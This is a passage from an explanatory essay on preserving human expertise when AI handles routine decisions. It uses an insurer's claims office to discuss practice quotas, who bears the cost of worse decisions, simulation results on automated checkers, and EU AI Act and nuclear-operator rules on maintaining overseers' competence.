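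*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied a similar idea to answering questions. It randomly assigned people to AI assistance chosen to improve immediate accuracy, learning or both. Here too, people answered every question themselves and only the kind of help varied.

Some employers use simpler rules. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists settings where people work without AI and a minimum number of cases that people must handle alone before they get access to it. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. These rules need no estimate of v, but they don't adjust when someone needs more practice.

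### Who gets the worse decision

A customer whose travel claim goes to the handler for practice has a 15% chance of a wrong decision instead of 10%, and later customers get most of the benefit. The best defence of this arrangement is that the insurer picks the claims at random. If practice prevents more wrong decisions than it causes, every customer has a better chance of a correct decision before anyone knows whose claim the handler will get. This argument is weaker for a customer who only ever makes one claim, and it fails if the insurer chooses claims from people who seem unlikely to complain.

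The insurer could tell customers about the arrangement and let them opt out. It could also reserve for people mainly those claims where the AI is only slightly better and a mistake is easy to correct. Where a mistake could cause permanent harm, giving someone a worse decision to train staff is much harder to justify, and using old cases or a second reader would be better.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) doubts that there is a sure remedy when a machine always takes over the same type of task, because the system that frees up most of people's judgement should often get priority. It suggests that people reflect on how their abilities may be declining. But if a router sends a claims handler no motor claims, the handler can't get them back by reflecting, whereas the manager can restore them by changing the router's rules.

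### When the AI gets much better

As the AI improves, giving a case to a person lowers accuracy more, and a practised reviewer has fewer AI errors to catch. If the AI were right on 98.5% of travel claims, reserving ten for a person would add 1.35 errors a month, and the AI would make only 1.35 errors in the other 90. Above 98.5% accuracy, practice on live claims would add more errors than even a perfect reviewer could prevent. The practice could still be worthwhile if the AI's rare errors were unusually serious or if the AI sometimes stopped working.

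*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* simulates organisations that rely on an automated checker and must cope when it fails. The organisations bear the full consequences of their errors and foresee the loss of skill, but they still choose less practice when the checker is better.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
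|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The organisations start rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods the gap between the best and worst of them has narrowed to about 6 points. But retraining cannot help with decisions made before it takes effect. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to work, an organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs.

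If the organisation with the best checker had to keep enough human skill to catch half of the errors during a failure, its costs would rise by about 15%. They would still be a third lower than with the intermediate checker. In this simulation, better automation makes it more expensive to keep people in practice, but it saves more than that practice costs.

### Who would pay

The insurer may not spend its savings on practice. If it reserves no claims, the handler spends about 35 hours a month deciding liability claims and checking the AI's other decisions. Reserving a tenth of the other three kinds of claim adds 4.5 hours, or 13%. A rival that reserves none can charge less, and its customers may not notice the difference for years.

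Employers also spend less on skill when other people bear the harm. In the same simulation, an organisation that uses the intermediate checker but bears only 30% of the harm keeps enough skill to catch 23% of errors, instead of 50%, when the checker fails. Making the organisation liable for more of the harm would give it a stronger reason to pay for skill.

*Managing the Human Fallback* gives a reason for firms to pay for building workers' skill even though workers can take it elsewhere. Firms whose salary scales stop them from outbidding rivals can attract workers by offering jobs that build skill. In the paper's model, this incentive favours the more skilled of the workers who are still less skilled than the AI, whereas a firm whose workers could not leave would give the least skilled the most practice. Competition for staff may therefore do little for beginners, who would have the strongest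 case for support from a professional body or the government.

If every firm had to give its staff a minimum amount of practice, no firm would gain an advantage by skipping it. Tomašev and colleagues want "safety floors" for AI agents, checks that nobody may skip on certain tasks to save time or money. They do not propose a floor for human practice, but one could work the same way.

### What the EU AI Act requires

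The AI Act does not set such a minimum. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so the duties would probably not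 apply to the claims office even then.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also weakened an AI literacy duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Even the stricter duty would not have kept anyone good at deciding motor claims, because it concerned knowledge of AI rather than skill at the task.

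The Act requires organisations to maintain overseers' skill only by implication. An organisation is arguably in breach if its overseer was competent in the first year but no longer is in the fifth. But Article 26 sets no minimum amount of practice, requires no regular test, and leaves organisations free to decide how they use their own resources. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox calls for stronger rules that would require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system and give them structured practice without it.

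US rules for nuclear reactor operators are much more specific. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, operators keep their active status only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, roughly a tenth of full-time hours. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume, and everyone takes an operating test each year. The paper suggests similar rules for people who check automated work, but with the minimum based on how many errors they need to catch rather than on hours. An insurer that adopted this approach would test its claims handlers without the AI every year and reserve more than a tenth of claims for them if they missed too many errors.
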